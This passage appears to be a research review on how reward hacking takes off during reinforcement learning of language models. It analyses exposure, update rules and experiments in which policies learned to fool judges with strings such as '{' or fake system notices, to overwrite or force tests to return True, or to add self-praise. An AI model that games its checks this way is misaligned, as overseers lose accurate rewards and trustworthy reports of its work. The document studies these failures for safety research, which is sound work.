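One sample can be enough under a different update rule. Natural policy gradient divides the reward for a sampled response by the response's probability, so it boosts rare responses much more than common ones. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this rule in *Beyond variance reduction*, on problems with two or three possible actions. With their step size of 0.025 and a reward 1 above the baseline (the value the trainer subtracts from each reward), a single sample of an action with probability 0.1% raises its logit by 25, which makes the action nearly certain.

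A policy trained by reinforcement learning can provably keep choosing a worse action forever. In one example with two actions, the share of runs that got stuck on the worse one rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. If the baseline subtracted from the reward is low, almost any action the policy tries becomes more likely, whereas a higher baseline makes a poor action less likely after the policy tries it.

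Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that when learning from samples, natural policy gradient and a rule that rescales every update to the same length can settle permanently on any action, even a bad one. Plain policy gradient converges to the best action, but more slowly. Their proofs cover a single situation with noise-free rewards, which is far from language model training.

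GRPO is closer to the plain update. The advantage it gives a lone accepted response depends on group size, not on how improbable the response was. That advantage is 2.47 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64, so larger groups give a rare exploit a stronger average push. This may partly explain why more responses per prompt led to earlier hacking in the runs by Deng and colleagues. Adam's rescaling could also make real training somewhat more aggressive than the plain update.

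### Rewards that don't stick

Rewarding a rare response may not make it more likely, even when the response is correct. He and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, on about 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. The Lean program checked every proof and made essentially no mistakes. For the first 800 theorems, they compared the probability of each accepted proof before and after training. The more likely a proof was before training, the more often training raised its probability, and the least likely accepted proofs almost never became more likely.

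*Rewarding the Unlikely* uses the term *rank bias* for the tendency of training to reinforce correct proofs that are already likely more than rare ones. The objective doesn't favor likely proofs, so the optimizer is the suspected cause, and the same bias appeared in a toy problem with a two-layer network. Taking two or three optimization steps per batch increased the probability of rare proofs more often, and so did reducing the reward for the most likely ones.

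This result probably applies better to exploits that work on a single prompt than to those that work on every prompt, because each proof is a long string that can earn reward on only one theorem.

Updates that favor other behaviors can also undo a gain. In the simple model, a group of eight ordinary attempts has no effect on a rare exploit because the group's advantages sum to zero. But real attempts differ, and if the accepted ones tend to begin with "To", training makes "To" more likely at the expense of every other opening, including "Thought". A group in which the verifier rejects the exploit directly lowers the exploit's probability. Lyu and colleagues observed that patterns they had planted in the policy became rarer unless the judge accepted them. The temporary drop in test rewriting in Wu and Tang's runs is probably another example.

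### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many rewards a takeoff needs. They combined a behavior's propensity and breadth into its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded samples per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{breadth},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in their runs. For example, one of their policies falsely claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed its answer in 2.13% of responses, and one judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded samples per step.

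The study covered fourteen families of exploit, including a lone "{", random characters, "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times, a fake system notice, a short claim of correctness in French and "Thought process:". A family's breadth was how often a judge accepted one string from it as the answer to each of 471 mathematics problems. The seven judges ranged from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable, to xVerify-0.5B-I, which accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

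The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, naturally produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would give a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by briefly fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three random seeds so that every pattern got every dose. The doses didn't depend on how often the judges accepted each pattern, which separates propensity from breadth. The researchers measured each policy's propensities and recorded the exposures before reinforcement learning began.

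The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four used four of the judges, each with two sets of problems (one hard and one easy) and three seeds. Nine used the other three judges, which the researchers held out to check whether the findings carried over. In the last three runs, the policy had received the same fine-tuning but without exploits. Onset here means the step at which a pattern's share of wrong but accepted responses has risen by at least five percentage points, provided the rise holds at the next check, ten steps later.

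An exploit took off in 12 of the 36 runs, all on the hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure.

| Score computed before training | Runs where it picked the first exploit (of 12) | AUROC on the 24 runs with four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |
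| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a pattern that took off scores higher than one that didn't, with 0.5 for guessing. The false-positive rate's AUROC of 0.937 is close to exposure's 0.974, but many of the comparisons are easy because they involve patterns that a judge almost never accepts. Identifying the first exploit within a run is harder, and the false-positive rate did so correctly only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate, and only the product of the two identified it.

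Of two judges, policies more often exploited the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers. That judge had 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers), and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had 93.3%, and policies exploited it in one of three runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%.

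On the four main judges, no pattern took off at the lowest dose, two of 112 did at the middle dose and seven of 112 did at the highest. The increase with dose just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

### Setting propensity against breadth

Lyu and colleagues planted so many patterns in the main runs that about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were exploit strings. They therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate.

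In four of these runs, the two patterns differed more in propensity than in false-positive rate. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, for example, the policy wrote "{" in about 2.5% of responses and "Thought process:" in about 0.6%, while the judge accepted them on 69% and 86% of problems. In the other two runs, the policy produced fake system notices a little more often than bare claims that its answer was provable, but the judge accepted the claims three times as often. The pattern with the higher exposure took off first in all six runs. Predictions based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong for the first four runs, and predictions based only on propensity would have been wrong for the last two.

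The test covers only clear cases. The researchers required the highest exposure to be at least 1.3 times the second highest, and they dropped one pairing before training because its two scores didn't disagree reliably enough. When two patterns have nearly equal exposure, chance probably has more influence on the outcome.

They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule blocking one pattern, to simulate patching the judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate changed nothing in two runs, because another pattern was already dominant. Blocking the dominant pattern let another take over and delayed the first onset by only 10 or 20 steps.

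The failed prediction fits the condition that breadth must exceed the acceptance rate of ordinary answers. Exposure favored the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's ordinary responses, so the notice had almost no advantage, and it never spread. The researchers tried a second score that takes this into account:

$$\frac{\hat p\,(b - a)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},$$

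where $\hat p$ is propensity, $b$ is breadth and $a$ is the acceptance rate of the starting policy's responses. Its AUROC on the 24 runs was 0.993. It also picked the winner in all 12 main runs with an onset and in all six two-pattern runs, though it too named the wrong pattern in the run where exposure failed.

### Hundreds of rewards before each onset

The most relevant result for the claim that one sample is enough is the number of rewards each pattern earned before it took off. That number was 234 to 804 in the main runs and 378 to 670 in the two-pattern runs. In a separate check, Lyu and colleagues trained against a judge they built to accept any answer the policy didn't put in a box. The exploit took off at about step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Taking off here means a rise of only five percentage points, so a behavior would have needed more rewards to reach half of all responses.

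The wait shrank in proportion to exposure. Across the 12 first onsets, a fit on logarithmic scales gave

$$\text{onset step} \approx 281 \times \text{exposure}^{-1.03}.$$

The fit predicts onset at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and about step 70 for an exposure of 4. Its exponent is close to −1, the exponent in the $1/p_0$ law.

The match is weaker evidence for that law than it looks. The exponent would also be −1 if every exploit needed a fixed number of rewards and received them at a constant rate. The fit uses 12 points from only three starting policies, and the actual onsets typically differ from it by a factor of about 1.5. It also leaves out runs in which an exploit would have taken longer than 300 steps, which probably makes the slope look shallower than it is.

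The rate of reward is better evidence that the exploits were already reinforcing their own growth. Winning patterns in the main runs were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate predicted from their initial exposure. If growth follows the simple equation, a five-point rise should give a ratio of about 2.3 for an initial exposure of 2 and about 1.5 for one of 10, both within the observed range. In the two-pattern runs the ratio was higher, 2.1 to 3.4, and every onset came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The difference might be because fewer planted patterns were competing in these runs.

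No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Of the 21 runs that used hard problems and planted patterns, 13 had at least one pattern above that level. Twelve of those 13 had an onset, and none of the other eight did. The clearest evidence that one occurrence isn't always enough comes from a run without planted patterns against one of the vulnerable judges. The policy produced exploit patterns five times in 76,800 responses, and none of them spread. If the fit held at such low exposures, a pattern with an exposure of 0.03 would need more than 10,000 steps to take off.

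The exact counts won't carry over to other training runs. The experiment used one small policy, 300 steps and a known list of exploits on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers planted the patterns, which may behave differently from those a model picks up naturally. The learning rate was low, at 10⁻⁶. A higher learning rate makes each reward change the policy more, so a policy could start to hack after fewer rewards.

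### Rarer hacks that still took off

In two experiments with higher learning rates, exploits spread from much lower exposure. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which the company asked Llama-3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, different in each run. Each run had 100 steps of 128 responses and a learning rate of 0.0001.

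| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The word "Tuesday" started with an exposure of about 0.2, or one rewarded story every five steps. This is about a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to an onset in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, yet nearly half the stories contained the word by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread more slowly, but that no level of rarity is safe.

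The data support the first half of that conclusion well, but the second half goes beyond them. The rarest word appeared in about one story in 640, and the run produced 12,800 stories, so the policy was nearly certain to write it at least once. A word that appears once in a million stories would have had only a 1.3% chance of appearing during the run.

The waiting times don't follow the $1/p_0$ law closely. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but spread only four times as fast. Part of the mismatch may come from noise in the measured starting rates. All six are multiples of 1/640, so the three rarest words probably appeared once, twice and three times in 640 test stories. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

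The more common words seem to have reached a maximum growth rate. Above a starting rate of 1%, doubling the starting rate saved three to five steps, which means the word's share grew by about 15% to 26% per step, however large it already was. Clipping or Adam's rescaling could cause this limit, whereas under the plain update the growth rate would keep rising.

Besides being rare, "Tuesday" may have spread slowly because it doesn't fit naturally into a forest story. Rewarding it also changed the stories. Nine other words the company tracked shifted by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron". Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shifts, since a copper key or a copper-colored leaf suits the setting.

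In other runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to satisfy explicit writing rules. The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero for a while, then rose to half in about 20 steps. The variation in the hidden reward within each group peaked within two steps of takeoff. A reward of 0 or 1 varies most when half the group earns it, so the growth equation gives the fastest rise at that point.

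The other experiment used a real exploit. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same run_tests() loophole as in the overwrite runs. Deng and colleagues cite this work as a case in which training quickly amplified a rare hack. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. With 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, and some of those attempts would have earned no reward.

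Hacking nevertheless began to spread rapidly within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. They solved another 14% but still overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

Fitting the simple equation to a starting rate of 0.09% and a takeoff at 80 to 100 steps gives a rough estimate of 145 to 180 rewarded hacks before half of all responses were hacks. For "Tuesday", it gives about 150 rewarded responses. Both estimates depend heavily on starting rates that are hard to measure, and real training doesn't use the plain update. But they suggest that even at higher learning rates, a takeoff needs far more than one reward.

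### Where the rewards can come from

In the simple model, a universal exploit and an instance-specific one need the same number of rewarded samples, because each sample raises the exploit's logit on its own prompt by the same amount. With the step size used above, either kind needs about 202 rewarded samples to go from 0.1% to half of the responses to that prompt. For a universal exploit, those samples can come from any prompt, but for an instance-specific exploit they must all come from one, and 202 is about six times as many responses as a prompt gets in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

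A reward on any prompt helps a universal exploit spread, but one reward is not enough if the exploit starts out rare. It needs dozens or hundreds of rewards, and they must come fast enough for it to spread before the run ends and while it still receives more reward than ordinary answers. Exploits that partially overlap between prompts fall between universal and single-prompt exploits. At an overlap of 0.1, ten rewards on other prompts have the same effect as one reward on the prompt itself.

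## How much does the probability before training decide?

A universal exploit earns no reward if the policy never writes it, so breadth matters only after the policy has produced the behavior. Lyu and colleagues combined breadth and propensity, the probability of the behavior before training, into a measure called exposure, which predicted the first exploit better than either factor alone. But they planted the exploits and tested only one small model. Other researchers have kept the loophole the same and changed the model or its earlier training, which better shows how much propensity matters by itself.

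### One percent of cheating examples

In *Countdown-Code*, the policy must write an expression that uses each of several given numbers once and equals a target number. It can edit two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and one with the test that checks the result. It can therefore cheat by making the test always return True, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Both tricks work on every puzzle, so both have a breadth of 1.

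The researchers first trained eight models on these puzzles with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

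Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six fine-tuned models then hacked heavily. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started hacking within 100 steps and hacked in over 96% of responses at the final evaluation. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. All six models almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, even after the fine-tuning. The cheating examples probably raised the probability of hacking only from negligible to small, and reinforcement learning produced the rest of the increase.

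The strongest evidence that propensity mattered is a run in which the researchers removed the cheats from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and changed nothing else. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, even though every puzzle still had the loophole, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

A second experiment suggests that Llama models can also learn to hack. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models started hacking later with 5% cheats than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, although it had stayed below 20% after the first experiment. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, roughly half as many as the first dataset, so the share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. The smaller dataset also contained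 far fewer honest solutions, which could have made honest solving harder and cheating relatively more rewarding. The researchers did not include Llama-3.1-8B in this test, so it might also start hacking if trained on a higher share of cheats.

Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which exploit the policy learned. Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by making the test return True, which is how o4-mini often cheated. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without seeing any of o4-mini's solutions, always changed the target instead. Both tricks work on every prompt, so breadth can't explain the difference. Model size might explain some of it, but the simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning amplified whichever trick each model was already more likely to try.

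### Biases that the policy found late or never

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared four exploits that earned the same bonus on every prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks for which a judge scores each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever the response had one particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers tested each feature on VerInstruct (which measures how well a model follows instructions) and HealthBench (which consists of health questions).

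They defined onset as the first step at which the reward had pulled clearly ahead of the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. Six of the eight runs reached onset, after 68 to 478 steps.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
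| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | never | |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | never | |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the last two features never spread because the policy rarely produced them on those tasks. The blessing phrases support this fairly well, since they spread faster than any other feature on HealthBench but not at all on VerInstruct, although the bonus was the same. Good wishes probably fit naturally into a reply about someone's health but rarely appear in a response to precise formatting instructions.

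Rarity doesn't explain the order of the other six, however. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the last column of the table gives the odds that a successful response contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each set of tasks, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Self-praise appeared mostly in weak responses, so a response that contained it usually had a lower rubric score, which offset some of the bonus. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, even without a bonus. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from six onsets in one model, but it held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

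When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B included the requested words every time, the blessing phrases 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time. Yet self-praise was the last feature to take off, so a model can reliably do something when asked and still take a long time to start doing it in training. The model followed the fixed format only 66% of the time, which seems to have slowed that exploit's spread after onset. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. Most of the other features gained at least 40 percentage points in the first 100 steps after onset.

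### Models that can hack but don't

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly failed attempt to produce reward hacking. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. One of the easiest exploits was to put a particular string in a comment. Every problem description included a hint that the policy could, in principle, use to work out the exploit. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings.

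The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the faulty checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and even some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the faulty tests missed.

Some of the failure may be because each exploit works only against its own checker, so a typical one would be rewarded on about 1 in 26 problems. Reading the hint and using it would be rewarded on nearly every problem, but it takes more steps and the models rarely did it unprompted.

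EleutherAI turned to supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning wasn't producing models that hacked at a cost it could afford. It trained four models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 other exploits. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b both found about 35% of the new exploits, so they were about equally able to hack. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS-20b still used about 25% of them, but Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this difference is related to how slowly the Qwen models learned to hack in reinforcement learning.

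The suspicion is plausible for these problems, but Qwen models aren't generally reluctant to hack. They hacked the most in *Countdown-Code*, and Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite LeetCode tests within about 100 steps. In both cases a single trick worked on every problem, while none of EleutherAI's 26 exploits did. How readily a model hacks seems to depend at least as much on the exploit as on the model family.

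EleutherAI later studied whether early signs could predict which exploits a model would learn. It again used fine-tuning, because this allowed many more experiments, gave smoother learning curves and avoided software problems with GPT-OSS-20b. As before, the group estimated hack rates by importance sampling. It took the opening text from a copy of the model that it had fine-tuned on exploits without reasoning. That copy's reasoning tends to lead toward an exploit while still sounding like the original model's.

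The estimates were far too low early in training, but their trend helped predict whether the model would eventually hack more than 10% of the time. The group fitted a line through the first few estimates for each kind of exploit and used its slope as the predictor. The AUC was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and a perfect 1.00 with three. Estimates based on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.52 with three checkpoints, and the probability of example exploits with no reasoning before them reached 0.45, both about as good as guessing.

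The perfect score comes from only 16 cases, six of which were exploits that the model learned. Most of the other ten came from control models trained on unrelated data, and distinguishing these from a model trained on exploits is much easier than predicting which exploit will become common in one run. EleutherAI makes the same point and notes that it did not test the method in reinforcement learning. If the result holds there, a rising propensity would be a better warning than any single measurement of it.

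### Rewards that carry no information

A dispute about random rewards helps show how much training can amplify an existing habit when the rewards don't depend on the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

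The model's habit of writing Python code seems to explain much of the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. When the researchers instead rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", the share passed 99% within 20 steps. Under that reward, using the word is an exploit that works on every prompt, and the model was already very likely to use it before training. This exploit took over far faster than any of those that started out rare.

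The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. The Llama models that the researchers checked for code wrote almost none, so training had no such habit to amplify. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it solved only 21% of those problems, compared with 40% of the ones it answered in plain language. Writing code more often would have lowered its accuracy. So a model's habits may have changed in training even if its accuracy didn't improve.

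Three competing explanations each attribute the effect to something the model already had. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. Under a random reward, every kind of response has an average advantage of zero, so the update without clipping favors none of them on average. Clipping at 20% lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, which could favor behaviors that are already common. Over 650 steps, code use and accuracy rose in their run with clipping but not in comparable runs without it. However, runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed and sometimes improved by chance, so this comparison doesn't establish that clipping caused the gains.

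Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problem from a benchmark released after both of them. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, where memory does not help. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did much better without the official chat template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization explanation by identifying layers of the network where training seems to switch the model from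 reasoning to recall.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue against both explanations. They prove limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful, though it does make the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, so memorized Qwen benchmarks can't fully explain the gains. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could earn reward by luck.

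A newer experiment suggests that the answers a model gives are also not enough to explain its gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo2 on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after it had read another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of responses. On responses written by the earlier checkpoint, it gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. On responses it had written itself, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The results varied widely between runs. The best run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the best run of the earlier one reached 14%.

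Mao and colleagues also trained a later OLMo2 checkpoint on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never went above 23%. The instruction was the same on every prompt, so the model presumably improved a general way of responding to it. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the test problems were synthetic.

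Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and use of clipping. The explanations could all be partly right. None of them involves random rewards creating a behavior from nothing. A habit that already appears in 65% of responses may grow without earning more reward than other behavior, but a rare exploit still needs rewards that favor it.

### Starting rates that mislead

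A higher starting rate doesn't always lead to an earlier onset. Some policies that Deng and colleagues trained to overwrite tests took longer to reach onset than others that hacked less at the start. Equal starting rates can also produce very different results. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. When they rewarded correct answers, one checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

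There are at least three reasons for this. One is that rare behaviors are hard to measure, so the apparent order of two policies could easily be wrong.

An exploit's rate also changes during the first steps of training, before the exploit has earned much reward. The odds ratios reported by Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for other behaviors can make an exploit more or less common. When that happens, the rate before training is a poor guide to the rate at step 50.

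The third reason is that propensity does not measure how much reward the exploit earns. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the loss of accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's initial frequency and its reward advantage. When the checker accepted a trigger only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. This fits the condition that an exploit's breadth must exceed the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, since a policy that solves more than half of the problems would not increase its reward by using such a trigger.

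### When a narrow exploit beats a broad one

The early growth of a behavior that the policy can only turn up or down everywhere depends on

$$p\,(b-a),$$

where $p$ is its propensity, $b$ its breadth and $a$ the acceptance rate of ordinary answers. Of two such exploits, the one with the larger product usually takes off first. If ordinary answers almost never pass, this reduces to propensity times breadth. A narrow exploit can therefore win if it is likely enough.

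Suppose the policy writes a narrow phrase in 3% of its responses, and the judge accepts it on 10% of prompts. The policy writes a universal phrase in 0.1% of its responses, and the judge always accepts it. At the start, with 256 responses per step, the narrow phrase earns about 0.77 rewards per step and the universal phrase about 0.26. The table shows how many steps each phrase, modeled separately, would need to reach half of all responses under the simple growth equation, with the same arbitrary step size as before.

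| Ordinary answers accepted | Narrow phrase (3%, breadth 0.1) | Universal phrase (0.1%, breadth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 101 |
| 5% | 79 | 107 |
| 8% | 196 | 110 |
| 10% | never | 113 |

The policy learns the narrow phrase much faster than the universal one when honest answers almost never pass, but not once they pass more than about 6% of the time. Learning of the universal phrase hardly slows as honest answers pass more often. High propensity can therefore make up for low breadth only on tasks that the policy mostly fails, or for an exploit that it learns to use selectively.

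A wrong program for a single task is the most selective kind of exploit, and it competes only with other answers to that task. Suppose a training set has 250 tasks, and the policy writes a certain wrong program in 20% of its attempts at one of them. The task's tests accept that program and reject all the policy's other attempts. Across all tasks, the program makes up 0.08% of responses. A universal exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses earns 1/80 as much reward. In the simple model, the program goes from 20% to half of the attempts at its task in about 160 steps, while the universal exploit would need about 10,000 steps to reach half of all responses.

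Zhang's runs on leaky tests resemble this case, except that the wrong programs did not clearly become more common during training. The models got reward from these programs mainly because they already tended to write them before training.

The advantage of a likely program also shrinks as the training set grows, because each task comes up less often. With 2,229 tasks instead of 250, the same program would need about 1,450 steps, while the universal exploit would still need 10,000. If the universal exploit started at a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, it would need only about 100 steps and would come first with either training set.

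## Does a short exploit have an advantage over a long one?

Most known universal exploits are only a few tokens long, so models could be learning them faster partly because they are short, not just because they work on every prompt. Length could matter in four ways. A short reply may be more likely to come up by chance, and the training loss may give each of its tokens more weight. Length limits and penalties may reduce the reward for longer, honest attempts. Some training systems also receive short replies before long ones.

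### Short replies are often more likely, but not always

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A sequence of three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each comes up once in 1,000 responses on average. A sequence of thirty tokens at 0.5 each comes up about once in a billion. Adding a token never makes a sequence more likely, because each token adds a zero or negative term to the sequence's log probability (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

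A sequence's probability falls quickly with length only when its tokens are hard to predict. Two hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a joint probability of 13%, while three tokens at 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.1%. Much of a long program is predictable once the policy has started writing it, so the probability of a long exploit depends mostly on the few tokens that determine whether the policy writes the exploit or something else.

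Many different texts can also show the same behavior, and its propensity is the sum of their probabilities. One pattern that Lyu and colleagues planted was a reply of 1,000 random characters, different for every problem. The policy would almost never write the same string twice. But in every starting policy, the patterns with higher planted doses appeared more often, and this pattern followed that trend.

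A short reply, however, can be very unlikely for a policy that usually reasons at length. To answer only "Thought process:", the policy has to write the phrase and then a marker that ends the response. Suppose it opens with "Thought" 1% of the time, completes the phrase in half of those cases, and stops right after the phrase once in every 10,000 times it writes it. The full reply then has a probability of one in two million.

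A policy can fail to discover an exploit even when it is a single word. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker to accept any response containing "python", and two base models collapsed when trained with it. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose about as it did with a perfect checker.

All of this concerns how likely a reply is before training, which propensity already measures, so exposure needs no separate term for length unless length also changes how much the policy learns from each reward.

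### How the loss weights each token

The GRPO update described earlier leaves out one detail. The original version first averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. If we ignore clipping, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}),$$

where $G$ is the number of responses and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Each token of a 5-token reply gets 100 times the weight of a token in a 500-token reply with the same advantage.

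*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias that dividing by response length causes. Shorter accepted responses get stronger updates and longer rejected responses get weaker penalties, so the policy learns to write short responses when it is right and long ones when it is wrong. The same division appears in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older method that GRPO builds on.

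The paper's fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter.

The division strengthens both rewards and penalties for a short exploit. The few tokens in "Thought process:" get a very strong push upward when the judge accepts it and an equally concentrated push downward when the judge rejects it. So the division should make a policy learn a short exploit faster if the exploit's breadth exceeds the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, and drop it faster if not.

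Later work disagrees about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the updates from accepted and rejected responses roughly balance. The paper argues that the effect is larger in GSPO, a related method that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only accepted responses with training on only rejected ones, and finds the same performance trends with and without the division. Both papers study ordinary reasoning, where accepted and rejected responses differ much less in length than an empty reply and an honest attempt do.

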